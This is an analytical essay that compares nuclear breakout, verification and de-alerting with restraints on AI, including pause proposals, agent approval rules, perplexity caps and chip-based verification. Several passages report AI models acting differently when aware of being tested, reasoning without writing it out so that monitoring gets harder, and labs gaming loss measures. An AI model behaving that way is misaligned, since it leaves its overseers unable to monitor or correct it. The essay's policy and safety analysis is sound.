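*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) says that commanders could reload the old coordinates "within seconds" and that the de-targeting agreement had "little military significance". *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative* (Waller, 1997) quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces as saying he could retarget and launch most of his weapons in minutes. A Russian admiral said it would take an hour for missiles on submarines.

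Critics also objected that neither side could verify the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997), defenders valued it as a symbol of better relations and argued that a missile launched by accident would miss. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* accepted that the agreement made an accidental nuclear war less likely. Blair disputed this for Russian missiles, which he said would automatically switch back to their main wartime targets if they had no other instructions. If he was right, the agreement did little to protect Americans from an accidental Russian launch, the accident that worried them most, though aiming American missiles at the ocean could still have protected Russians.

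Waller, who wanted the United States to build missile defences, complained mainly that politicians' claims about detargeting made the public complacent. Waller counted at least 147 occasions by the end of 1996 on which senior American officials had said that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States. On at least 33 of them, Clinton or Vice President Al Gore said that no nuclear missiles at all were aimed at the country, although China had rejected an offer to detarget its own. Waller took the technical criticisms from unnamed experts, but the speeches were public and easy to check.

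In January 1995, eight months after the detargeting agreement took effect, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase" was activated for the first time. Officers needed about eight minutes to establish that the rocket posed no threat, only a few minutes less than their procedures allowed for a decision to retaliate. Detargeting did not extend that deadline, because commanders could retarget the missiles in seconds.

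Blair and colleagues wanted measures that would take longer to undo. Crews could pin open the switches that ignite a silo-based missile's engines, so that someone would have to enter each silo before a launch. About half of the US submarines at sea already needed some 18 hours to become fully ready. Removing warheads would take weeks to reverse, and satellites and inspectors could confirm the removal. In May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries, but aides quickly explained that he had meant only that Russia would stop aiming missiles at them.

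A government can order any of these measures as easily as it can order detargeting, but some of them require physical work to reverse. AI companies have a similar choice. Turning on approval prompts is like detargeting, because the company can simply turn them off again. Closing an agent's access to the payment system is more like putting warheads in storage if the company needs its bank's consent to restore that access.

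### From a permitted model to a dangerous one

A September 2026 proposal for a pause in frontier AI development, modelled on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, would limit how capable models can be based on breakout time, the time needed to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one. Even a skilled, well-funded team should need at least two to three years. A model would count as gravely dangerous if it could carry out AI research entirely by itself, with each version building a better one, or if it could enable attacks with biological weapons. Most plans for a pause instead set a fixed ceiling, such as today's best models, a list of dangerous capabilities or a maximum amount of computing power.

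The main argument is that better models speed up further AI development. Researchers already use AI to improve training and investigate new ideas, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous model should take less time than going from 60 to 80. A model at 80 per cent might be harmless in itself but still leave too little time to catch someone who secretly went further.

The author contrasts this with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does not make the other half any faster to produce. That is true of the quantity of material but not of its enrichment. Most of the enrichment work comes early, so the last stretch can be short for uranium as well as for AI. Engineers can calculate the remaining separative work, but nobody has an agreed unit for the distance to a dangerous AI model, so the percentages in the proposal are only illustrative.

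This uncertainty is the reason for the wide margin. The author wants to be confident of at least one real year of warning, partly because many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. If the true time is a third of the estimate, a three-year estimate still leaves a year of warning, while a one-year estimate leaves only four months.

Meeting the target would probably require giving up some existing AI capabilities. The author thinks that, at the current pace, fully automated AI research is only one to two years away, which is less than the proposed minimum. One remedy is to delete existing weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and the proposal names OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos/Fable 5.1. Deletion cannot set AI back further than the best models already available to download, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the most advanced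 ones. Adding that lag to the one to two years gives about 18 to 32 months, so by these estimates, deleting every more advanced model might still leave less than two years.

The proposal would therefore limit chips as well. A stronger permitted model could leave the same breakout time as a weaker one with twice as many chips. The limits would change with events. If someone leaked a method that made training much more efficient, the body in charge could order the deletion of the best permitted model and fall back to the one before it. If someone released a model above the ceiling, the body could reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold.

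Much of this rests on judgement, as the author largely acknowledges. The one-year minimum is "somewhat arbitrary", the forecast of one to two years is a personal belief, and the choice of models to delete is a "gut instinct". The forecast also assumes the current pace of the whole industry. A secret team would have fewer people and chips and should be slower, which would make the true breakout time longer than 18 to 32 months. But the author also assumes that a ban would stop most research into more efficient methods, and the breakout time would be shorter if it didn't.

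*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued during a pause, a training run that would take three years on a hidden set of chips would take one year if it began a year later, and four months if it began two years later. Growth in computing power would shorten the time further, and in Gan's model this growth limits how long a pause can hold.

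The same paper argues that researchers have no reliable way to predict when models will develop dangerous capabilities. This is a problem for any pause based on breakout time, which can't be calculated without knowing when a model would become dangerous. The paper therefore recommends stopping well before a dangerous model exists. Once someone has trained one, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which the paper expects to require more invasive measures. At that point, training time no longer provides a safety margin, and safety depends on how long it takes to make the existing model autonomous, which may be only seconds.

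### Designing AI without agency

One response to both clocks is to build AI that has no drive to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this called Scientist AI. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

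Bengio and colleagues describe an agent as a system with intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (ways to act on the world) and goals (preferences for some outcomes over others). They argue that dangerous agency needs all three, so removing one should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but is meant to have no goals and almost no affordances, since it can only report probabilities.

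If this worked, the absence of agency would be part of the system's design instead of a rule about its use. The obvious objection is that someone could put the model in a loop, and Bengio and colleagues raise it themselves. A user could ask repeatedly what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have a program carry out the answers, and feed back the results. This is almost the same loop as in the tutorial. Written as a rule for choosing an action *a*, it is

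a\* = the action with the highest Q(goal achieved | situation, a),

where Q is the probability that the model assigns. The model only makes predictions, but the system around it pursues a goal.

Bengio and colleagues propose a technical guardrail, in which another copy of Scientist AI estimates the probability that a question or answer will cause harm and blocks it if that probability exceeds a set threshold. They add that technical measures alone cannot remove the risk, and call for laws and international treaties. The guardrail can stop an ordinary user, but whoever runs the system can switch it off. Bengio acknowledged this in an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, saying that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, or tell the AI to "fend for yourself".

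In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a defender of the approach gave a better reply, arguing that how people train a system matters even if they can later turn it into an agent. A system rewarded for long-term results in the world is almost certain to become an agent, whether or not its developers want one. A predictor trained only for accurate answers may become one if somebody builds the loop, but people can choose not to build it. The defender also pointed out that an honest predictor's answers do not depend on what people will do with them, whereas an agent might choose its answers to bring about an outcome.

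The critic in that exchange agreed that people can choose to create agents but doubted that they can easily choose not to. The critic argued that once a model's answers regularly lead to actions, some kind of agent can arise by accident, even without feedback. A model that has learned to predict deceptive agents might also apply that knowledge to itself.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take up the risk of accidental agency. They forbid any training signal based on what happens after people use the model's predictions. Under stated assumptions, they prove that

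probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R should be small because serious harm would require many false predictions that fit together, and few possible predictors would make them. It argues that C should be small because nothing in training rewards causing harm. The paper does not measure either number for a real system. It also lists requirements for the step that sorts factual claims from things people have merely said, but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

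Even if the proof holds for a real system, it covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that people build on the predictor. They place any agency the system needs in separate code that people can inspect. This could help an auditor with access to the code find a breakout, but it would not slow the breakout down.

The project has since moved closer to building agents itself. Bengio told Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, and that the same predictor could form the basis of one with similar safety guarantees. The rule above would then use the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, instead of the user's goal alone. Bengio hopes to train the resulting agent so that the guarantees carry over. But an operator who controls the plain predictor could still omit the safety goal when querying it.

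Scientist AI therefore addresses a different danger from the one a policy-only restraint leaves open. It is meant to stop a model from acting on goals nobody gave it, while the first clock measures how quickly a person could give it goals and the means to pursue them. It would not necessarily slow the second clock either, since one of its intended uses is to help researchers build even more intelligent AI, though more safely. Cost is a more immediate obstacle. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the idea, had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while a frontier model would need billions.

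## Defining a breach and detecting it

Outsiders can object to the removal of an approval step only if they have agreed on what counts as a breach and can find out when one has happened.

In the nuclear case, the limit can be a number. Iran promised in 2015 not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent. Inspectors can wipe surfaces inside a plant to collect microscopic particles, and a laboratory can measure their enrichment. In early 2023 the IAEA reported particles of up to 83.7 per cent from Fordow, where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60 per cent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the agency later said it had no further questions. The discussion was about how the particles had got there, and nobody had to argue about what the figure meant.

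Autonomy has no such unit. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what the user does, and one user can pass through several of them in an afternoon. A workable rule needs an observable proxy for autonomy.

### Where to draw the line

The simplest rule requires a person to approve each action, so any unapproved action is a breach. The rule must define a single action, because a person who approves a script approves every command in it. It also does not ensure that the person reviews what they approve. Someone who approves 500 actions an hour has about seven seconds for each, and the record would look much the same if a program clicked "yes" instead.

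A limit on the time between approvals looks more like an enrichment cap, since minutes are easy to measure. But the number of actions that nobody has reviewed is

U = n × r × t,

where n is the number of agents working at once, r the actions each takes per minute and t the minutes between approvals. One agent taking ten actions a minute does 300 things in half an hour, and two hundred such agents do 60,000. A limit on t alone loosens whenever models get faster or an operator runs more of them. Limiting U would fix that, though someone would still have to decide what counts as one action.

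A rule can instead list the kinds of action that an agent may not take alone, such as paying money or deleting records. This is coarser but often easier to check, because many of these actions involve somebody else. A bank, for example, keeps its own record of each payment, which the agent's operator cannot edit. General-purpose tools are a weak point, because an agent with a web browser may be able to pay, publish and delete through it. The list therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach. If the rule sets a payment limit, operators can also split a large payment into several small ones that fall under it.

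Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is much easier to count. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the same problem will return about two years after a tenfold cut in the threshold (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1).

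Capability limits relate more directly to the harms people fear. Some developers' safety frameworks name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One way to test for this is to have novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. Such trials take time, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation organization METR (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

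Neither compute nor capability measures autonomy, though limits on them can slow the development of models that would be more dangerous without approval.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, is the most prominent recent proposal of this kind. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not give a number for the first limit or specify who would check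 compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, since the 2015 agreement with Iran also had limits that loosened over time. But most of those changes had set dates, so anyone could tell whether Iran was acting too early. When a limit loosens once safeguards are adequate, the timing depends on who judges the safeguards, and a lab that wants to go further can argue for a new limit instead of breaking the old one.

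As a yardstick Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^L,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers take the measurement after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well.

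The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor and treats progress in compression as the key to understanding progress in AI. A compression score captures broad ability in one number, does not max out as benchmarks do, and may signal abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. A verifier would most value having this score early, before the reinforcement learning that could make a model riskier.

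OpenAI published scores for 13 models on held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. So the measure picks up a change that outsiders would want to know about.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models illustrate this. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities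 Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a short analysis of downloadable models, estimates that their capability at a fixed perplexity rises 52 per cent as fast as it does at their frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If that carried over to the leading labs, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, though that would still be very useful to anyone trying to respond in time.

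Kaplan also expects labs to game the loss measure. A developer could change how training winds down, add a second training objective or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Each would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. To lower a model's score on the capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Enriched uranium is harder to disguise, because material enriched to 60 per cent stays at 60 per cent however the operator ran the plant.

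Kaplan's remaining worry is that if pretraining were capped, labs would train smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, in which any flaw in the rewards can teach bad behaviour. Among four recent Claude models, the misalignment score in automated audits (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. More pretraining also carries a risk, because OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan answers that better pretraining would improve the monitoring models as well.

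Labs would have trouble sharing a limit even if none of them cheated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that different data and different ways of splitting text into tokens produce different scores. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A common limit would need a shared test text that no lab had trained on, and someone trustworthy to keep it.

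Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators embedded in the labs, with access similar to staff's, would check the results. This design seems better, but it depends heavily on the evaluators. The models most likely to speed up AI research are often unreleased, so the commercial pressure to score well doesn't apply to them.

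Outsiders might not learn of a breach until months after it happens. Anthropic's figures include an unreleased model from August 2026 with a loss of 0.238. If Anthropic had promised not to go below 0.240 on its own scale, it would have broken the promise that August, and the public would have found out three to four months later, when Kaplan published the chart.

### How nuclear inspectors work

Nuclear inspection begins with declarations. States report how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors compare these accounts with what they find. The basic check is a subtraction:

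material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

If every measurement were perfect, the balance would be zero unless material had gone missing. Real measurements have errors, which add up in a large plant. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 per cent of that, or 80 kg. A loss must be about 3.3 standard errors, or 260 kg, for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing it with only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, so material for 32 bombs could go missing in a year before inspectors could reliably detect the loss. Monthly balances with the same percentage error would lower the threshold for a single month to about 22 kg, still enough for more than two bombs.

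Inspectors therefore check more than the accounts. They seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them since the last visit, and they leave cameras running between visits. They also check that a plant's layout matches the design the state declared, since an extra pipe could carry material past the measuring points.

How often the IAEA checks each nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into metal bomb components. The agency's safeguards glossary lists estimated conversion times, which the agency considers when setting its timeliness goals.

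| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

A state could convert metal into components in about a week, so an inspection system that met its one-month goal might still report the loss after the components were ready. If the interval between checks should be no longer than the time a breach takes, an AI approval rule that someone can switch off in seconds needs continuous checking.

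Accounts, seals and cameras also work only at sites inspectors know about. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that finding secret sites depends largely on tips from national intelligence agencies. The older safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. That failure led governments to strengthen the system greatly. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each type of treaty, covering the spread of nuclear weapons, the size of the American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. This record is encouraging, but it includes at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and would omit any violation that nobody discovered.

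### What outsiders can see of AI

Large training runs, like enrichment plants, need scarce equipment, buildings and electricity. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw 42 megawatts. It is hard to buy that many chips or arrange that much power without suppliers, utilities and intelligence agencies noticing. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 3,000 chips and about 4 megawatts for the same period, and could fit inside an ordinary data centre. A forbidden run is harder still to spot at a company that already owns hundreds of thousands of chips for permitted work.

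Baker concentrates on checking training that uses thousands of specialised chips, through mechanisms built into the chips. Companies and governments will object that inspectors could expose their data and software. Baker answers that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The lack of precedent is another obstacle, but all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors checked research reactors before they checked all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspection of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends developing private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and starting an incomplete inspection system early so that governments can expand it quickly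 when they have the will.

Baker argues that with these preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control overcame. The argument also assumes that dangerous AI development needs very many chips. McCandlish's disclosure about training compute makes that assumption less safe than it was in 2023.

The most developed design for such chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. *Part III* of a series on the design (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes ways rival states could come to trust it. They could examine an existing processor, design a new one together, or have each bloc build its own and put both in every device, with the device locking if its two processors disagreed. Inspectors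 would watch production, and a registry would track the chips afterwards.

Some finished devices would go for detailed testing. If inspectors sample a share p of them and someone has tampered with n, the chance of testing at least one bad device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If inspectors test one chip in a thousand at random, the chance of picking at least one compromised chip is 63 per cent when 1,000 are compromised, about 10 per cent when 100 are, and 0.1 per cent when only one is. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that a few would be enough to break rules about deploying or fine-tuning a model, and that one might be enough to steal it. Random testing therefore protects a limit on training much better than a limit on autonomy.

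Building checks into hardware speeds up detection. Suppose cheating brings a gain of g each month until others stop it, and they need d months to detect it and a months to act. The cheat then gains about g × (d + a). Near-real-time checks bring d close to zero, which weakens the incentive to cheat as well as raising the odds of getting caught. They also reassure an honest party that its rival does not have a secret year-long head start, which removes one reason to cheat first. Others still need time to act, unless the chip itself blocks forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie model agreements of both kinds and find that they could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though the model treats each state's choices and the outcomes as binary.

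Such a system would not cover the AI chips that already exist without the extra processor, so governments would have to deal with those separately. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. That exemption makes sense for a limit on frontier training, but it would leave out the small agent described earlier, which ran on a programmer's own computer.

Removing an approval step needs no new chips, buildings or power, and the only certain evidence may be a changed line in the operator's settings and logs. Outsiders might notice that an agent now works through the night, or answers faster than a person could read the request. But they would see the same signs if human approvers worked night shifts or approved requests carelessly. A provider that hosts the model may see more.

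An operator can send each log entry to an outside party immediately, which makes later editing obvious. A FlexHEG processor might also block a model's output unless it receives a digitally signed approval. But neither measure can establish that a person read the request before approving it, or that the operator isn't running a second copy of the model elsewhere.

Inspectors enforcing a 1987 treaty had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which closely resembled it from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are learning to interpret the inside of a model, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally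 accept. Even a perfect method of this kind could not detect a breach of an approval rule, because the model is identical before and after the breach and only the software and people around it differ.

### Why parties may refuse to be checked

Even when a check is technically possible, the party under restraint may refuse it. *Dual Use Deception* (Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) explains why agreement is harder to reach on some technologies with both military and civilian uses than on others. A rival can check from a distance if the two uses look different, but inspectors have to come close if they look alike. What else the inspectors then see depends on how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Agreement is hardest when the uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded. The paper's data on modern weapons technologies support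 this.

Autonomous agents fit that description well. An approved action and an unapproved one can be identical, and companies use agents on their own code, accounts and correspondence. To confirm every approval, an inspector would have to read much of what the business does. According to the theory, rules work better when a breach looks different from compliance. "No payment above a set amount without a signature" is easier to check than "no excessive autonomy", and the inspector needs to see only the payments.

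Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), identify a related difficulty. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If A is the least transparency that would assure the rival and S the most that the state can safely allow, an agreement is possible only when

A ≤ S.

Coe and Vaynman study Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to prove disarmament could also have helped an enemy attack the government. They find the same trade-off in the great-power rivalries of the interwar period and the Cold War.

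For AI, the gap between A and S depends on what the check reveals. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but the company published them anyway, so disclosing a single number was an acceptable risk. Complete logs of an agent's work would show an outsider which systems the agent can reach and what its operator is working on, and an attacker could use both. Armed forces would risk even more by sharing such logs.

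Privacy-preserving checks are meant to lower A. If a chip can prove that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the model or the data, the inspector learns little beyond that fact. Nobody has a comparable way to prove that a human exercised judgement. Companies, unlike hostile states, can let in outsiders bound by confidentiality, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators. These evaluators could inspect approval settings as well as models. But their access also depends on the company's promise, and a company that meant to drop its restraint could end the access first.

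### Signs and detection times

The detection times below are rough estimates, apart from the IAEA's goal in the first row.

| Restraint | What outsiders could observe | Likely detection time |
|---|---|---|
| No diversion of highly enriched uranium from a declared site | Accounts, seals, cameras, particle samples | Goal of one month, with full access |
| No secret enrichment plant | Purchases, satellite images, informants | Months to years |
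| No training run above 10²⁶ operations at a new site | Chip orders, construction, power demand | Weeks to months |
| The same limit inside an existing data centre | Little without inspectors or special chips | Months, or never |
| The same limit with working FlexHEG chips | Reports from the hardware | Minutes to days |
| No model beyond a perplexity or capability limit | The lab's own scores, evaluators' tests | Weeks with embedded evaluators; otherwise months |
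| No payments by an agent alone | The bank's records, compared with signed approvals | Days to weeks |
| No more than a set time between approvals | The operator's logs, unusual speed or hours | The next audit |
| A person approves every action | The operator's settings and logs | The next audit, or never if the operator falsifies them |

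## Whether others can respond in time

Outsiders who discover a breach after a month may still be in time if the response window is long enough for them to both detect it and act on it.

The time needed to respond to a breach includes deciding whether it matters, which alone can take governments months. A 1989 American assessment cited by Gan, on how to verify the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, separated the task of collecting information from those of judging how significant any cheating was and having countermeasures ready in time.

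How far the response window outlasts the breakout time depends on how quickly the advantage builds. If the party that broke out gains g a month once the capability is usable, and a lead of L would be lasting,

response window = breakout time + L / g.

Suppose two software companies promise that a person will approve everything their coding agents do. One secretly turns approval off and gets 25 per cent more work done, in line with Anthropic's figure for auto mode. Each month it pulls ahead by a quarter of a month's work. If it needs a lead of six months' work for the advantage to last, the other company has 24 months to respond, even though turning approval off took seconds. If the other company finds out after three months and takes one more to turn off approval for its own agents, it ends up only one month's work behind.

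The rival's response ends the restraint instead of restoring it. What can keep both companies to their promise is the expectation that the other would follow, because then going first gains little. If each side can break out, the first one's head start is

head start = detection time + decision time + rival's breakout time − own breakout time.

When both sides start from the same position, they take equally long to break out, so the first mover's lead is the same whether breaking out takes a minute or a year. Whether the restraint holds then depends on how soon the rival follows and how much a lead of that length is worth.

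### The 1946 plan

The first American plan for controlling nuclear energy relied on a balance of this kind. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would take over the world's uranium supplies, bomb material and dangerous nuclear plants. The report became the basis of the Baruch Plan.

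Acheson's committee considered leaving atomic energy to national agencies that promised not to use it for war, with inspectors to watch them. The committee saw little hope of security in this policy-only restraint and rejected it at the outset.

The consultants did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its plants against the host country. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, quotes their answer that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token, and that "the real protection" was that other nations would have similar plants and material on their own territory. The founding charter was to specify where plants and stockpiles could go, so that no country had a strategic advantage.

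The plan would reduce two terms in the head-start formula. Detection would take almost no time, because a government that seized an international plant would give what the consultants called "a clear signal of warlike intent". The rivals' breakout time would also be about the same as the offender's, because they would have plants of their own. Without those plants, they would be years behind. Acheson's committee used five years as its example for a well-equipped nation starting from scratch, and thought that American scientific secrets might save it one of those years.

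A secret plant would give no such signal, and the balance would have taken years to build. Until then the main facilities would stay in the United States. The consultants wrote that this would leave the country in a favourable position if the plan broke down, which they meant as a reassurance to American readers but which was unlikely to reassure the Soviet Union.

Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, interprets the plan as deterrence by mutual latency, in which each country refrains from building a bomb because the others would follow. Ford compares it to the "weaponless deterrence" that Jonathan Schell proposed in 1984 and doubts that it would be stable in a world without nuclear weapons. An earlier Hudson Institute paper was more favorable, saying that the ability to rebuild weapons deserved consideration as one way to deter breakout after abolition.

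Ford also points out that latency mattered less when the superpowers had more than 60,000 weapons between them, because a new state's first bomb changed little. As arsenals shrink, the same bomb gives a larger advantage, so L is smaller and the response window is shorter.

### Schelling's rearmament race

Schelling's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) explains why the balance might fail if no state had nuclear weapons. Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, argues that nobody can abolish the ability to build them. He compares asking whether a disarmed state "has the bomb" to asking whether Switzerland has an army. Switzerland doesn't really have one, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. He thinks a useful answer would be a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years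 to build its first two. India, having already built some, might need a few weeks or less.

Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. Schelling expects a "responsible" government to hide some bomb material in case of war, and to assume that others have too. Once a major war seemed likely, every former nuclear power would therefore race to rearm. The first to succeed might bomb its enemies' nuclear facilities, or threaten to unless they let in its inspectors. Schelling concludes that "the urge to preempt would dominate" and that every crisis would become a nuclear crisis.

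On this argument, even a head start of a few days could be decisive, because whoever broke out first could use those days to stop everyone else before they matched the breakout.

Schelling considers that governments might announce that they would promptly answer any rearmament with their own, or might even agree on a joint crash programme to give each side a minimum deterrent. O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings (2012), similarly proposes that an abolition treaty contain clear rules for how major powers could rearm after a violation. Such rules would cut decision time because governments would not have to settle during a crisis what they were entitled to do.

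If plutonium is as easy to hide as Schelling says, the first state to rearm could not be confident of destroying its rivals' supplies, and they might finish their own bombs a few weeks later. A first strike is therefore less attractive than he suggests, but it would not be safe to rely on leaders seeing this in the middle of a war.

### Taking missiles off alert

The same dispute exists over weapons that are already built. Blair and colleagues wanted measures that would take longer to reverse than detargeting, so that leaders would have to wait out a false alarm.

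The proposal included a reserve to protect against a surprise attack. After all the recommended American steps, six submarines with up to 576 warheads would remain undetectable at sea, though their crews would need at least a day to prepare a launch. Russia would keep 128 to 400 warheads on two submarines and another 9 to 18 on trucks hidden in the field. Satellites could count the submarines in port, and inspectors could check most of the other steps under START. The steps also had a precedent in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took bombers and 450 older missiles off alert within days. A week later, Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 Soviet land-based missiles.

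Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, reach the opposite conclusion. Writing at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they argue that a missile that cannot launch promptly invites an attack. Storing warheads at a few sites would be worse still, because an enemy might cripple American retaliation with only a few weapons. In a crisis, each side would fear that the other could restore its forces faster. This could start a "regeneration race" in which crews neglect safety, or the United States might hesitate to restore its forces because doing so would look like preparation for war. Bailey and Barish also think cheating would be hard to detect, since no inspector could rule out a hidden set of duplicate warheads.

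Schelling shares part of this worry. If warheads and missiles are kept apart, an enemy can attack either or the road between them. He asks for detailed simulations of what each side could do in a crisis, how fast and how visibly, before anyone changes the existing arrangements.

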